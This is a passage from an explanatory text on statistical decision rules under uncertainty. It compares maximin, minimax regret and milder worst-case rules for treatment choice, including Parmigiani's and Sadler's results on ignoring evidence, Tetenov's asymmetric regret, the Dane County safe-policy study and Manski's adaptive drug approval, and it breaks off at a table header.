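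Maximin broke the second condition when better nursing raised the recovery rate under strain 1 by 0.35 for both treatments, because the innovation's share fell from 60% to zero. Minimax regret gives the innovation to 80% of patients before and after the change, because the extra recoveries cancel out of every regret. A related condition, for a chooser who can mix options, is that mixing every option with the same third option, in the same proportions, should not change her choice. Minimax regret satisfies this condition because the mixing shrinks all regrets by the same factor, but maximin can violate it because the third option may hedge one original option better than another.

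Milnor showed that if a planner satisfies the first two conditions together, respects dominance and ignores the labels on the states, she has to treat the states as equally likely. Her choice then depends on how she divides up the possibilities. With two states, b = 0.3 and b = 0.9, the innovation's average is 0.6 and she adopts it. If she lists the bad state three times, once for each reason why the innovation might fail, the average drops to 0.45 and she rejects it. Savage argued similarly, in answer to Chernoff, that a rule that ranks options consistently and obeys the sure-thing principle practically defines a set of personal probabilities. But the planner adopted rules like minimax regret because she had no probabilities she trusted.

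Stoye (2011) moved the comparison to Wald's statistical setting and derived maximin, minimax regret and several other criteria from axioms within one framework. In another 2011 article, *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, Stoye treats menu dependence as a sign of how much uncertainty a person perceives. If a planner knew the state, the option with the least regret would be the one with the highest payoff, and adding an option she does not choose could not change her choice among the others. When adding such an option does change her choice, an observer can infer that she is unsure of the probabilities.

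Puppe and Schlag (2006) let the set of possible outcomes differ between states and found that Milnor's axioms still lead to maximin if the ranges of payoffs overlap. If the payoffs in some states are always lower than in all the others, the axioms also allow a chooser to ignore those bad states. In the version of the ladder example where the man's house might burn down, maximin treated all his plans as equal. He could ignore the state with the fire without breaking any of the axioms and compare his plans in the other two states. He would then replace the ladder whatever the test showed, as before.

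## Do regret rules also ignore evidence?

Savage thought the charge of ultrapessimism applied to maximin but was irrelevant to minimax regret. Parmigiani (1992), in *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism*, disagrees about minimax regret and gives an example in which it ignores relevant evidence and maximin does not.

### A test that minimax regret ignores

The example below differs from Parmigiani's but has the same feature. A disease has three strains, and the planner can keep the status quo or use one of two new drugs, X and Y. The payoffs are recovery rates.

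| Treatment | Strain 1 | Strain 2 | Strain 3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Drug X | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Drug Y | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

A free laboratory test for strain 1 comes back positive with probability 0.9 if strain 1 is spreading and 0.1 if strain 2 or 3 is.

The obvious plan is to use drug X after a positive result and the status quo otherwise. Its expected recovery rates are 0.38, 0.62 and 0.55 under the three strains, so it guarantees an expected rate of at least 0.38. Without the test, the planner can guarantee at most 0.314, by giving drug X to four patients in seven and keeping the rest on the status quo, so a planner who follows maximin uses the test.

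Under minimax regret, the planner rejects the obvious plan and keeps everyone on the status quo whatever the test shows. Under strain 3, the obvious plan has a regret of 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.25, whereas the status quo has a regret of 0.2 under every strain. No other plan has a maximum regret below 0.2. Averaged over strains 2 and 3, the regret is 0.2 for the status quo and 0.35 for each new drug. Each test result is as likely under strain 2 as under strain 3, so using a new drug after either result raises the average above 0.2, and the regret under at least one of the two strains must then exceed 0.2.

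A more accurate test would not help. If the test is wrong with probability ε under each strain, the obvious plan has a regret of 0.2ε under strain 1 and 0.2 + 0.5ε under strain 3. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the planner accepts almost 0.2 more regret under strain 1 to reduce regret by 0.0005 under strain 3, which is the kind of trade Savage objected to in the ladder example.

The two rules disagree because their results depend on different strains. Recovery is poor under strain 1 whatever the planner does, so a test for that strain has value under maximin. The planner's largest regrets come from confusing strains 2 and 3, which this test does not distinguish.

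### Why three states are enough

Parmigiani also proves that in problems with two final options, for every table of payoffs or regrets with at least three states, there is some experiment that a minimax chooser will ignore.

Such experiments exist because a planner with two options chooses only one number, the share d that gets the innovation. Her payoff or regret in each state is a straight line in d, and at most two of these lines determine the best worst case. If each result of an experiment has the same probability in those two states, the experiment cannot improve that worst case, however much it would tell her about the third state. If there were only two states, such an experiment would carry no information.

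In the running example, the innovation's possible values of 0.3 and 0.9 determine the minimax regret share of two thirds. Suppose a study would reveal how far b is from 0.6, but not in which direction. If the planner learns that b is 0.6, she should adopt the innovation. But if she learns that b is 0.3 away, 0.3 and 0.9 both remain possible and her largest regret stays at 0.133. She would use the study if it were free, since it helps in the other states, but she would pay nothing for it.

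### What an experiment is worth

Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and the value of information*, argues that minimax regret is less vulnerable to this criticism than it first appears. There are problems in which no experiment has any value to a maximin chooser, but one can always devise an experiment that a regret minimiser would value.

We can check this by working out the value of a perfect experiment, which reveals the state before the planner chooses. She then gets the best attainable payoff in every state. If g is the payoff she can guarantee without data, the experiment is worth

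min over s of [max over c of w(c, s)] − g

under maximin. Under minimax regret it brings her regret down to zero, so it is worth the whole of the largest regret she would otherwise face.

| Problem | Value under maximin | Value under minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo 0.5, innovation 0.3 to 0.9 | 0 | 0.133 |
| Ladder | 0 | 1.64 |
| Two strains | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Three strains | 0.086 | 0.2 |

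An imperfect experiment cannot be worth more than a perfect one, so a maximin chooser would not pay for any experiment in the top two problems. The regret figure can be zero only if some choice is best in every state, and then there is nothing useful to learn. The regret figure is also never smaller than the maximin figure. If a choice's largest regret is r, its payoff in each state is at most r below the best attainable in that state, so its worst payoff is at most r below the lowest of those best payoffs.

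Sadler adds that Bayesians, who maximize expected payoff using probabilities for the states, also decline to pay for some relevant experiments. For example, a planner who thinks all values of b between 0.3 and 0.9 are equally likely would not pay for the study of how far b is from 0.6. She expects a recovery rate of 0.6 both before and after the study, so she adopts the innovation whatever the result.

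This weakens Parmigiani's objection, but I don't think the cases are quite alike.

Whether a Bayesian would refuse to pay for the study depends on her beliefs. A planner who gives probability 0.45 to b = 0.3, 0.4 to b = 0.6 and 0.15 to b = 0.9 would pay up to 0.03 for it, because she would keep the status quo if she learned that b was either 0.3 or 0.9. A regret minimiser would pay nothing, whatever anyone believed. In the three-strain example, she would ignore the test even if every doctor she asked was almost certain that strain 1 was spreading.

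### Planners who care about a quantile

So far, the planner has cared about average outcomes. In a January 2026 revision of their work, Guggenberger and colleagues show that if she instead cares about a quantile, such as the median, minimax regret can ignore a trial's results however large the trial is.

Their result assumes that every outcome lies between 0 and 1 and that the planner cannot rule out any distribution of outcomes, except that she may know the status quo's quantile, q. She judges a decision rule by a quantile of the outcomes it produces, taken over the combined variation from chance in the trial results, any random assignment and the patient's own response. The result covers every quantile except the very highest, with a technical convention for the very lowest.

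| What the planner has | Minimax regret choice | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Trial of both treatments, neither quantile known | Any rule | 1 |
| Trial of the innovation, q above 1/2 | Never adopt | 1 − q |
| Trial of the innovation, q equal to 1/2 | Any rule | 1/2 |
| Trial of the innovation, q below 1/2 | Always adopt | q |

Never adopting is the only optimal rule when q is above 1/2. When q is below 1/2, the paper leaves open whether other rules tie with always adopting.

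These results arise because a small change in the distribution of outcomes can make a quantile jump. Suppose a treatment gives 49% of patients an outcome of 0 and the rest an outcome of 1, so the median is 1. If a planner moves 5% of patients to a treatment that gives everybody 0, the share with an outcome of 0 rises to 51.55% and the median drops to 0, while the average falls by only about 0.026. A rule that responds to trial data always has some small chance of picking the wrong treatment. If the share of zeros under the right treatment is below 50% but close enough to it, that chance is enough to move the median from 1 to 0.

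If the status quo is known to have a median of 0.6, keeping it has a regret of at most 0.4, since the innovation's median cannot exceed 1. Any rule that might adopt the innovation can have a regret of 0.6. So the planner never adopts it, even after a trial of a million patients.

This depends on the planner knowing only the median of the status quo's distribution. Guggenberger and colleagues find that if a planner has no data but knows the whole distribution, a range of treatment probabilities, starting at zero, can be optimal. They have not extended that analysis to planners with trial data.

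### When ignoring evidence is sensible

Ignoring evidence can also be reasonable. *When Ignorance is Bliss* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2004) describes a doctor who has to decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis and then learns the patient's address. She knows how common each disease is among her patients. She also knows that tuberculosis may be more common in some neighbourhoods, but she doesn't know which.

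Suppose a third of such patients have tuberculosis, there are two neighbourhoods, and the doctor wants to make as few wrong diagnoses as possible. If she ignores the address and always diagnoses flu, she is wrong one time in three, whatever the link between address and disease. There may be no link, in which case no use of the address can do better, so ignoring it is the maximin plan.

Minimax regret gives the same answer here. The address might identify the disease perfectly, but tuberculosis could be the disease in either neighbourhood. Averaged over those two possibilities, any plan that sometimes diagnoses tuberculosis is wrong more than a third of the time. A Bayesian who treats the neighbourhoods symmetrically would also ignore the address. All three agree because the doctor knows the address but not which disease it indicates.

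She would learn this from past cases. Grünwald and Halpern consider a Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior over how often patients with each disease live in each neighbourhood. If her first patient had tuberculosis and the second comes from the same neighbourhood, her probability that the second also has tuberculosis rises from 0.33 to 0.4.

They point out that learning from so few cases can make decisions worse. In one of their examples, the two diseases are equally common, the address is irrelevant, and one kind of mistake carries a loss of 1.4 while the other carries a loss of 1. After four past cases, the Bayesian's expected loss is about 14% higher than if she had ignored the address. But if the address identified the disease perfectly, someone who ignored it would lose 0.5 more per patient than the Bayesian, much more than the extra 0.07 she loses when it is irrelevant.

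Their defence therefore works best when records are scarce. A maximin doctor would still ignore the address after ten thousand cases, since the records could mislead her if there were no link. A regret minimiser would eventually use the address, because a diagnosis based on many records is rarely much worse than the best possible one, while ignoring the address can still lead to a regret of one third.

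### Choosing a plan or choosing after the data

The maximin doctor ignores the address if she fixes her whole plan in advance. If she instead waits to apply maximin until she knows the address, she does something worse.

Once she knows the neighbourhood, the chance that this patient has tuberculosis could be anything from 0 to 1, even though she knows that a third of all patients have it. Statisticians call it *dilation* when an observation widens the range of possible probabilities, as it does here whichever neighbourhood she observes. In the worst case, always diagnosing flu is now certain to be wrong, so she tosses a coin and is wrong half the time. Applying minimax regret at this stage leads to the same coin toss.

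Before she learns the address, the doctor can foresee that without it she will diagnose flu and be wrong a third of the time, and that with it she will be wrong half the time. She would therefore accept an added chance of error of up to one sixth to avoid being told. Grünwald and Halpern credit the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld with pointing this out, which he took as evidence against applying minimax after the data arrive. They also prefer the plan fixed in advance, and would rather the doctor ignored the address than tossed the coin.

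The doctor who waits goes wrong by guarding against possibilities that cannot both be true. In each neighbourhood, she allows for every patient there having tuberculosis, although only a third of patients have it overall. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, a later paper on the same problem, describes the difference as two games against a bookmaker.

*Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* matches planning ahead with a game in which the bookmaker picks the probabilities before the doctor sees anything. In the other game, the bookmaker picks them after seeing the address, and can choose different probabilities for each neighbourhood.

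A chooser who fixes a whole plan never gives anything up to avoid information, because she can always plan to disregard it. Savage's objection is only that she may disregard too much. If the objection is that a rule sometimes ignores relevant evidence, Savage was wrong to exempt minimax regret, and Parmigiani's objection stands. But Savage originally complained that no amount of relevant experimentation would make a difference, and that is still mainly a problem for maximin. It arises whenever there is a state in which even the best option yields no more than the chooser can already guarantee. A regret minimiser who cares about average outcomes and has a finite list of states will always respond to a test that identifies the state accurately enough, unless she already has an option that is best in every state. If she cares about a quantile instead of the average, she can be as unresponsive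 to trials as the maximin planner.

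## Less extreme ways to guard against the worst case

A planner who finds maximin too cautious can still give the worst case extra weight. Economists and statisticians have proposed several rules for this, most with a number that sets how cautious she is. At its most cautious setting, each rule below matches maximin in the running example and keeps everyone on the status quo.

The status quo is again worth 0.5 and the innovation between 0.3 and 0.9. Some of the rules also use the planner's best guess about the innovation. Suppose she gives probability 2/3 to b = 0.9 and 1/3 to b = 0.3, so the innovation's expected value is 0.7. If she trusted this guess completely, she would give everyone the innovation.

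### Sets of probabilities

A planner who cannot settle on one prior may still be able to say that some priors are reasonable and others are not. In 1989, the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler analysed a rule for someone in this position. She scores each option by its lowest expected payoff over a set C of probabilities:

maximise over c: min over P in C of E<sub>P</sub>[w(c, s)].

They derived the rule from conditions on a person's preferences. One condition, uncertainty aversion, requires that if she is indifferent between two options, she likes an even mixture of them at least as much as either. Another, certainty-independence, requires that mixing both options with the same sure payoff, in the same proportions, does not change which one she prefers. Anyone who meets these and some more basic conditions chooses as if she had a set of probabilities and applied the rule to it.

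Certainty-independence is weaker than the usual condition, which covers mixing with any third option. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, give an example of why someone might want the weaker version. One option pays 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, and another pays the reverse. A person who knows nothing about the two states might be indifferent between the options. But mixing the second option equally with the first gives a sure 1/2, while mixing the first with itself leaves all the uncertainty.

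A simple way to build the set is to start from the planner's best guess and let a share e of her belief go to any states at all. The innovation's expected payoff is lowest when that whole share goes to b = 0.3:

0.7(1 − e) + 0.3e = 0.7 − 0.4e.

This is at least 0.5 when e is at most 0.5, so she adopts the innovation unless she puts more than half of her belief on the worst case. With e = 0 she maximizes expected payoff, and with e = 1 she follows maximin.

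For values of e in between, her choice depends on the size of the possible loss. If the innovation's worst outcome were 0.499 and its expected value were still 0.7, she would adopt it for any e up to 0.995, while maximin would still reject it.

### Bewley's inertia

Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory* also uses a set of probabilities but does not assume that a person can rank every pair of options. If some probabilities in the set favour one option and some favour the other, the person has no preference between them. The paper also assumes inertia, meaning that the person leaves the status quo only for an option they prefer to it. They therefore switch only if the new option has a higher expected payoff under every probability in the set.

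In the running example, Bewley's rule and Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule almost always agree. The status quo is worth 0.5 under every probability, so the innovation is better under all of them exactly when its lowest expected payoff is above 0.5. The rules differ only when e is exactly one half, where Gilboa and Schmeidler's allows either choice and Bewley's keeps the status quo.

Bewley's rule and Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule can differ much more when the value of the status quo varies. In the example with two strains of a disease, the status quo is worth 0.2 against strain 1 and 0.5 against strain 2, and the innovation is worth 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose the planner thinks the probability of strain 1 is between 0.1 and 0.5. The innovation has the higher expected payoff only if that probability is above 0.2, and part of her range is below that, so under Bewley's rule she keeps the status quo. Gilboa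 and Schmeidler's rule compares the lowest expected payoffs, which are 0.35 for the status quo and 0.42 for the innovation. Under that rule she switches everyone to the innovation if she has to treat all patients alike.

Bewley's rule is close to the gain rule described earlier, but with probabilities in place of states, and its answer also depends on which option came first. *Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* (2000) points out that inertia also gives no guidance on which alternative to choose when several are each better than the status quo under every probability.

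Gilboa and colleagues combine the two approaches. They use Bewley's rule for preferences a person could prove to others, and Gilboa and Schmeidler's for choices she must make without proof. Their Caution axiom links the two rules. If she cannot prove that an uncertain option is at least as good as a sure payoff, she must consider the sure payoff at least as good.

For a planner whose status quo has a known value, Caution nearly assumes the conclusion, because it places the burden of proof on the innovation. Gilboa and colleagues themselves call it a demanding assumption, and they mention that it can be relaxed by using a smaller set of probabilities for choices than for proofs. In the running example, the planner might count a claim as proved only if it holds for every e up to 1, but choose with e = 0.3. She could not prove that the innovation is better, but she would adopt it because its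 lowest expected payoff would be 0.58.

### Weighing the worst against the best

A planner with no best guess can use a rule that the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951. She gives a weight α to an option's worst payoff and the remaining weight to its best. The innovation then scores

0.3α + 0.9(1 − α) = 0.9 − 0.6α,

and the status quo scores 0.5. She adopts the innovation if α is at most two thirds. With α = 1, the rule is maximin.

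Hurwicz showed that considering only an option's best and worst outcomes, though it seems arbitrary, follows from conditions that look harmless. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* gives a simplified proof. Two of the conditions are that the labels on the states do not matter, and that merging two states does not matter if each option gives the same outcome in both.

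To see how these conditions work, suppose there are three states and two innovations. Innovation A is worth 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9 in the three states, and B is worth 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. Each is worth the same in the first two states, so we can merge them. A is then worth 0.3 and 0.9, and B is worth 0.9 and 0.3. These differ only in their labels, so the planner must be indifferent between A and B. But relabelling the original three states turns B into an option worth 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9. She must be indifferent between this option and A too, even though it dominates A.

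Hurwicz's conditions therefore conflict with dominance. Maximin does too, since it ranks the two options equally because both have a worst case of 0.3. She could use dominance to break such ties, but the rule would still not depend on how many states are good or how likely they are.

### Giving up part of the guarantee

*The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions* (Hodges and Lehmann, 1952) proposes a compromise for someone who has a guess about the probabilities but does not fully trust it. She decides how much of the maximin guarantee to give up, then maximizes her expected payoff within that limit.

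In the running example, giving the innovation to a share d of patients guarantees 0.5 − 0.2d and has an expected payoff of 0.5 + 0.2d. If the planner will give up at most c of the guarantee, she needs 0.2d to be no more than c, so

d = 5c, up to a maximum of 1.

With c = 0.05, a quarter of patients get the innovation. The planner expects a recovery rate of 0.55 and is sure of at least 0.45. She would have to accept c = 0.2 to give the innovation to everyone.

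This rule doesn't require a precise guess. Any expected value above 0.5 leads to the same share of one quarter, and any value below 0.5 leads to a share of zero. Even if her guess is badly wrong, she loses no more than she agreed to risk.

The rule with a share e of belief on the worst case is closely related. It maximizes

(1 − e) × expected payoff + e × worst-case payoff,

so it trades the same two quantities at a fixed rate, whereas Hodges and Lehmann set a limit on the loss. In the running example, a fixed rate leads the planner to treat everyone or nobody, except when e is exactly one half, while a limit can lead her to split the population.

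Savage's complaint about Wolfowitz's allowance for tiny differences also applies to c, since the theory gives the planner no way to choose between 0.05 and 0.01. But she chooses c once, before comparing the options, so she cannot apply the allowance repeatedly.

### Unequal regrets

Minimax regret treats a loss from adopting a bad innovation like an equal loss from rejecting a good one. A planner who cares more about harm from her own changes can multiply the regret from wrongful adoption by a weight k. The weighted regrets in the running example are 0.2kd if b = 0.3 and 0.4(1 − d) if b = 0.9. As before, the planner sets the two equal, which gives

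d = 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2k).

Two thirds of patients get the innovation when k = 1, as before, and half do when k = 2. The share falls towards zero as k grows.

*Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria* (Tetenov 2012) applies such weights to trial data. If the estimate of the innovation's effect has a normally distributed error, the planner should adopt the innovation when the estimate exceeds a certain multiple of its standard error. This rule is a one-sided hypothesis test, and each value of k corresponds to a significance level, the probability of adopting an innovation that is exactly as good as the status quo. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (Tetenov 2014) summarizes the results.

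| Weight k on wrongful adoption | Significance level of the test | Share in the running example, without data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 34% | 40% |
| 102 | 5% | 1.9% |
| 970 | 1% | 0.2% |

A planner who uses the conventional 5% test acts as if harm from a bad innovation were 102 times as important as an equal benefit lost by rejecting a good one. Tetenov concludes that aversion to losses cannot easily justify the conventional levels, since even weighting harm three times as heavily as lost benefit leads to a 34% test.

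The weight is so large because the 5% test almost never adopts an innovation that is much worse than the status quo. An innovation that is slightly worse passes almost 5% of the time but does little harm. The largest expected loss from wrongful adoption is therefore only about 0.008 standard errors. The test rejects an innovation that is 1.45 standard errors better than the status quo about 58% of the time, for an expected loss of about 0.84 standard errors, which is about 102 times as large.

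If the planner instead counted all mistakes of one kind as equally bad, whatever their size, a weight of 19 would be enough to justify a 5% test. An innovation almost identical to the status quo would then determine the result, because she would wrongly adopt it 5% of the time if it were slightly worse and wrongly reject it 95% of the time if it were slightly better. Measuring mistakes by their size makes more sense because her choice hardly affects patients in either case.

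### What happens when there is a trial

The milder rules differ from maximin most clearly when the planner has data. For example, maximin rejects the earlier plan of adopting the innovation if more than half of 101 trial patients recover, because the plan's worst-case welfare is 0.4916. The table gives the most cautious setting at which each rule ranks adopting for everyone, or following the trial, at least as high as never adopting. For the Hodges and Lehmann rule, it gives the smallest c that permits each plan.

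| Rule | Adopt for everyone, no data | Follow the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Share e of belief on the worst case | 0.5 | 0.97 |
| Hurwicz weight α on the worst payoff | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Guarantee given up, c | 0.2 | 0.0084 |
| Weight k on wrongful adoption | 2 | about 47 |

The trial would almost certainly lead the planner to the right choice if b were 0.3 or 0.9, so her expected welfare under her best guess is (1/3) × 0.5 + (2/3) × 0.9 = 0.767. Following the trial beats never adopting if (1 − e) × 0.767 + e × 0.4916 is above 0.5, which is true when e is below about 0.97.

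An even more cautious planner could demand stronger evidence. If she adopted the new treatment only after ten recoveries out of ten, she would use the trial for any e up to about 0.9998. Stricter requirements reduce the possible loss much faster than the possible gain, so for any e below 1 there is some trial she would use. Savage's complaint that no amount of evidence matters therefore applies to this rule only if e is exactly 1.

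She would also respond to the data if she waited for the result and then updated every probability in her set. With e = 0.5, the innovation's lowest expected value would be about 0.88 after 90 recoveries in 100 patients.

Hurwicz's rule makes odder use of a trial because its score depends only on the best and worst states. The best state for the trial plan is b = 0.9. Requiring 70 recoveries out of 101 instead of 51 almost eliminates the shortfall in the worst state, and the planner would still almost certainly adopt if b were 0.9. The stricter requirement therefore scores higher at any ordinary value of α. But if b were 0.6, she would adopt less than 5% of the time instead of 98%, and this failure does not affect the score.

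### Removing states that the data make unlikely

Another way to soften maximin is to use the data to rule out some states. The planner calculates a lower confidence limit for the innovation's value, using a method that gives a limit above the true value in at most 5% of samples. She then ignores any values below the limit and applies maximin to the rest, so she adopts the innovation if its lower limit is above 0.5.

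If 90 out of 100 trial patients recover, the limit is about 0.84 and she adopts the treatment. The limit is above 0.5 only if at least 59 recover, so the rule is the same as the 5% test described earlier.

The planner gives up the guarantee that her expected welfare will be at least 0.5 in every state. She is guaranteed only that, whatever the true state, her chance of adopting an inferior innovation is at most 5%. The confidence level does not limit how much harm such a mistake would do, although in this trial her worst-case expected welfare is still about 0.4996.

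Choosing a higher confidence level is another way to be more cautious. After 57 recoveries, she would adopt with a 90% limit but not with a 95% limit. Bewley (1988), in *Knightian Decision Theory and Econometric Inference*, argues that we can interpret a confidence region as the range of estimates we would get by updating a standard set of priors on the data. On this interpretation, a statistician who waits for a significant result is unknowingly following something like the inertia rule. Bewley adds that we would then want to know how much uncertainty aversion the 5% level implies.

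A confidence limit can also allow for uncertainty that more data would not remove. In the earlier example of a policy tested abroad, the effect at home could be up to 18.75 lower than the effect in the nearer country, and the estimate had a standard error of 3.9. To get a 95% lower limit on the effect at home, the planner subtracts both 18.75 and 1.645 × 3.9 from the estimate. She adopts the policy only if this limit is above zero, which requires an estimate above about 25.2. Her worst-case expected loss is then about 0.03, compared with 0.66 when she adopted the policy whenever the estimate was above 18.75. More precise estimates would lower the threshold, but never below 18.75.

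### Changing a policy only where the data support it

In *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues combine confidence limits with worst-case bounds to revise policies already in use. They consider policies that assign actions by a fixed rule, such as treating everyone with a score of 10 or more and no one else. Because people with lower scores are never treated, even unlimited records would not show how the treatment affects those people.

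To say anything about those people, the planner has to make an assumption, such as that average outcomes under each action change by at most λ from one score to the next. If she knows the average outcome of treated people with a score of 10, she can then infer that the average for people with a score of 7 would be at most 3λ lower if they were treated. She extends the treatment to them if this lower bound is above their current average outcome, and otherwise leaves the policy unchanged.

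In one illustration, the treatment helps people at every score, and the existing policy gives it to those with scores of 10 or more. The safe policy extends it to scores of 4 or more, which raises welfare by 2.5%. Treating everyone would raise welfare by 4.2%, but the planner does not do this because her assumption does not rule out harm at the lowest scores.

The method maximizes worst-case welfare. Because the value of the existing policy is known from the records, this is the same as maximizing the smallest gain over that policy, for the reason D'Adamo gave. With unlimited records, the new policy cannot be worse than the old one if the assumption is true. With limited records, Ben-Michael and colleagues replace the known averages with confidence limits that hold for all scores at once. The guarantee then holds only with a chosen probability and up to an error that shrinks as the sample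 grows. The guarantee also covers only the average outcome, so some groups could do worse under the new policy.

They applied the method to a risk assessment that judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, use when deciding whether to release people awaiting trial. The assessment gives each person up to six points for the risk of a new violent crime and flags those with four or more. The data came from 1,891 cases in an experiment that randomly determined whether the judge saw the assessment.

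With 80% confidence limits, the safe policy depended on how bad the planner considered a new violent crime compared with flagging someone. If a crime was between 1 and 11 times as bad, the safe policy flagged only people with six points, which reduced the number of flags by 95%. If a crime was at least 11 times as bad, the safe policy kept the existing threshold of four points.

The researchers' assumptions about the effects meant that the new threshold could only be more lenient, not stricter. They limited how much effects could change between neighbouring scores to three times the largest jump they saw. For people without a flag, the estimates hardly varied, so the limit was tight enough to extrapolate to higher scores. For people with a flag, there was a large jump between five and six points, so the limit was loose and the effect of flagging someone with fewer than four points could be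 almost anything. A different multiple could give different bounds, but the researchers found that changing it had little effect on their conclusions about the threshold.

They also examined the part of the system that recommends either cash bail or release on a signed promise to return to court. When they allowed for any sampling error and weighted new violent crimes heavily enough, the safe policy was the existing one. Some of the uncertainty came from small samples, with only two or three cases in some of the relevant categories. But the system always recommends cash bail when either of two risk scores is above four, so the records contain no cases where it recommended release despite such a score, and more years of records under the same rule would not add any.

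## Approving innovations and learning over time

A planner who gives every patient the status quo treatment has the same kind of gap in her records as the bail system in Dane County. She learns nothing about the innovation, so its worst case doesn't change, and next year she has the same reason to reject it.

### The cost of never trying

Suppose patients arrive in ten yearly cohorts of equal size, and the planner adds up the cohorts' recovery rates. If she always uses the status quo, which cures half of patients, the total is 5. If she instead gives the innovation to 1% of the first cohort and it cures only 30%, the total is at most 4.998, because nothing she learns can raise a later cohort's rate above 0.5. A planner who applies maximin to the total therefore never tries the innovation, however far ahead she looks. If its true cure rate is 0.9, avoiding that possible loss of 0.002 means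 forgoing a gain of 3.6, because she could have discovered the rate in the first cohort and gained 0.4 in each of the other nine.

She could still learn from patients in other countries. If another country adopted the innovation and its records ruled out any cure rate below 0.55, she would switch everyone to it. But if every country follows maximin and starts with the same information, none of them will be the first to adopt it.

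In *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity*, Manski counts this lost learning as a disadvantage of institutions that favor existing policies. Adopting an inferior new treatment is an easier mistake to discover, because its use produces data. Manski (2007) applies this point to medicines in *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval*. If the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug that is worse than the existing one, later monitoring may reveal the error, but if it rejects a better drug, use of that drug stops and often nobody discovers the mistake.

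### How drug approval treats the two errors

Before the FDA considers a new drug, the manufacturer tests it in three phases. The first usually involves 20 to 80 healthy volunteers, the second several hundred patients, and the third several hundred to several thousand. Together they take about six years.

The analysis starts from the null hypothesis that the new drug is no better than the standard treatment or a placebo. By convention, a drug that is no better may have at most a 5% chance of passing the test. The researchers then choose a trial size that gives a drug with a clinically important advantage a 10 to 20% chance of failing. They therefore accept two to four times as much risk of wrongly rejecting a drug as of wrongly approving one.

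This is much milder than maximin, because strong data lead to approval. In the running example, where the test requires 59 recoveries in 100 patients, a drug that cures 65% would pass about nine times in ten. In a trial of 1,000 patients, a drug that cures 55% would pass about as often. Maximin would reject both drugs whatever the results.

In July 2026, Manski argued that clinical researchers should stop using hypothesis tests to choose treatments. The theory of testing gives no reason to tolerate one type of error more than the other. It also does not account for how much patients lose from each error, and in its standard form it compares only two treatments.

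Researchers also tend to read a statistically insignificant result as evidence that a treatment does nothing. Manski's example is an early trial in China of the drug pair lopinavir–ritonavir, in 199 patients with severe COVID-19. Within 28 days, 19 of the 99 patients on the drugs died, compared with 25 of the 100 on standard care alone. The 95% confidence interval ran from 17.3 percentage points fewer deaths to 5.7 points more. Because the interval included zero, the researchers concluded that they had observed no benefit, and US treatment guidelines described the findings as negative. Manski thinks a clinician could reasonably have taken them as suggestive evidence in favour of the drugs. Larger trials later found that the drugs did not reduce deaths, but the first trial was too small to establish that.

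The main argument for the convention is that a new drug should bear the burden of proof. Manski concedes that this may be reasonable when doctors know standard care works well, which was not true of COVID-19 in early 2020. Manski and Tetenov link the convention to the medical precept "First, do no harm" and to the FDA's demand for "substantial evidence of effect". They interpret both as signs of strong risk aversion, in which a fall in the recovery rate matters more than an equal rise.

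Risk aversion can justify some caution. Manski's work on splitting populations includes a formula for a planner who values the logarithm of the recovery rate, so that a fall from 0.5 to 0.4 matters more than a rise to 0.6. If the innovation's recovery rate could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9, this planner would use minimax regret to give it to 53% of patients, compared with 67% without risk aversion. Withholding it from almost everybody until it passes a 5% test is much more cautious. Tetenov calculated that such a test suits a planner who weights harm about 100 times as heavily as lost benefit.

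The convention also affects how large trials have to be. A trial comparing surgery with observation for melanoma enrolled 1,939 patients. Its designers had accepted a 17% chance of missing a five-percentage-point difference in survival, which Manski translates into a tolerable regret of 0.17 × 0.05 = 0.0085. He and Tetenov found that 488 patients would have been enough to keep the largest regret within that limit, even after counting a common side effect of the surgery as a loss of one fifth of a patient's welfare. Smaller trials cost less and can finish sooner.

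### Adjusting the share for each cohort

The approval decision changes a drug's use abruptly. Before it, usually less than 1% of the relevant patients receive the drug, all of them in trials. Afterwards, the drug is either used without limit or not used at all. Manski proposes increasing or reducing the drug's use gradually as evidence arrives, with a method called *adaptive minimax regret*. The planner applies minimax regret to each new cohort, using what she knows at the time.

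Suppose the cohorts are large enough that she can ignore sampling error and use experience to rule out some values of the innovation. The status quo is still worth 0.5.

| Cohort | Possible values of the innovation | Share under minimax regret | Share under maximin, given the same range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 to 0.9 | 67% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.45 to 0.8 | 86% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.55 to 0.7 | 100% | 100% |

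The second share is (0.8 − 0.5)/(0.8 − 0.45), by the formula given earlier. In the third cohort the innovation is sure to be better, so the two rules agree. But a planner who follows maximin would stay in the first row unless somebody else supplied the evidence needed to reach the third.

If the innovation's true value is 0.6, the three cohorts have recovery rates of 0.567, 0.586 and 0.6, and every later cohort also gains 0.1 over the status quo. If the true value is instead 0.42, the range narrows to between 0.35 and 0.6, then to between 0.38 and 0.45, and the shares of the three cohorts given the innovation are 67%, 40% and zero. The first cohort loses 0.053 and the second 0.032. The losses then stop because the planner has learned that the innovation is worse than the status quo, whereas the gains from a good innovation continue.

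The range may narrow slowly because outcomes take time to observe. Manski's 2007 paper gives a hypothetical example of a deadly disease, where the planner wants to maximize the average number of years that patients live in the five years after treatment. The planner knows that the status quo gives 3.5 years. The innovation gives 4.3, but the planner starts with no information about it.

| Years since introduction | Possible average for the innovation | Share receiving it |
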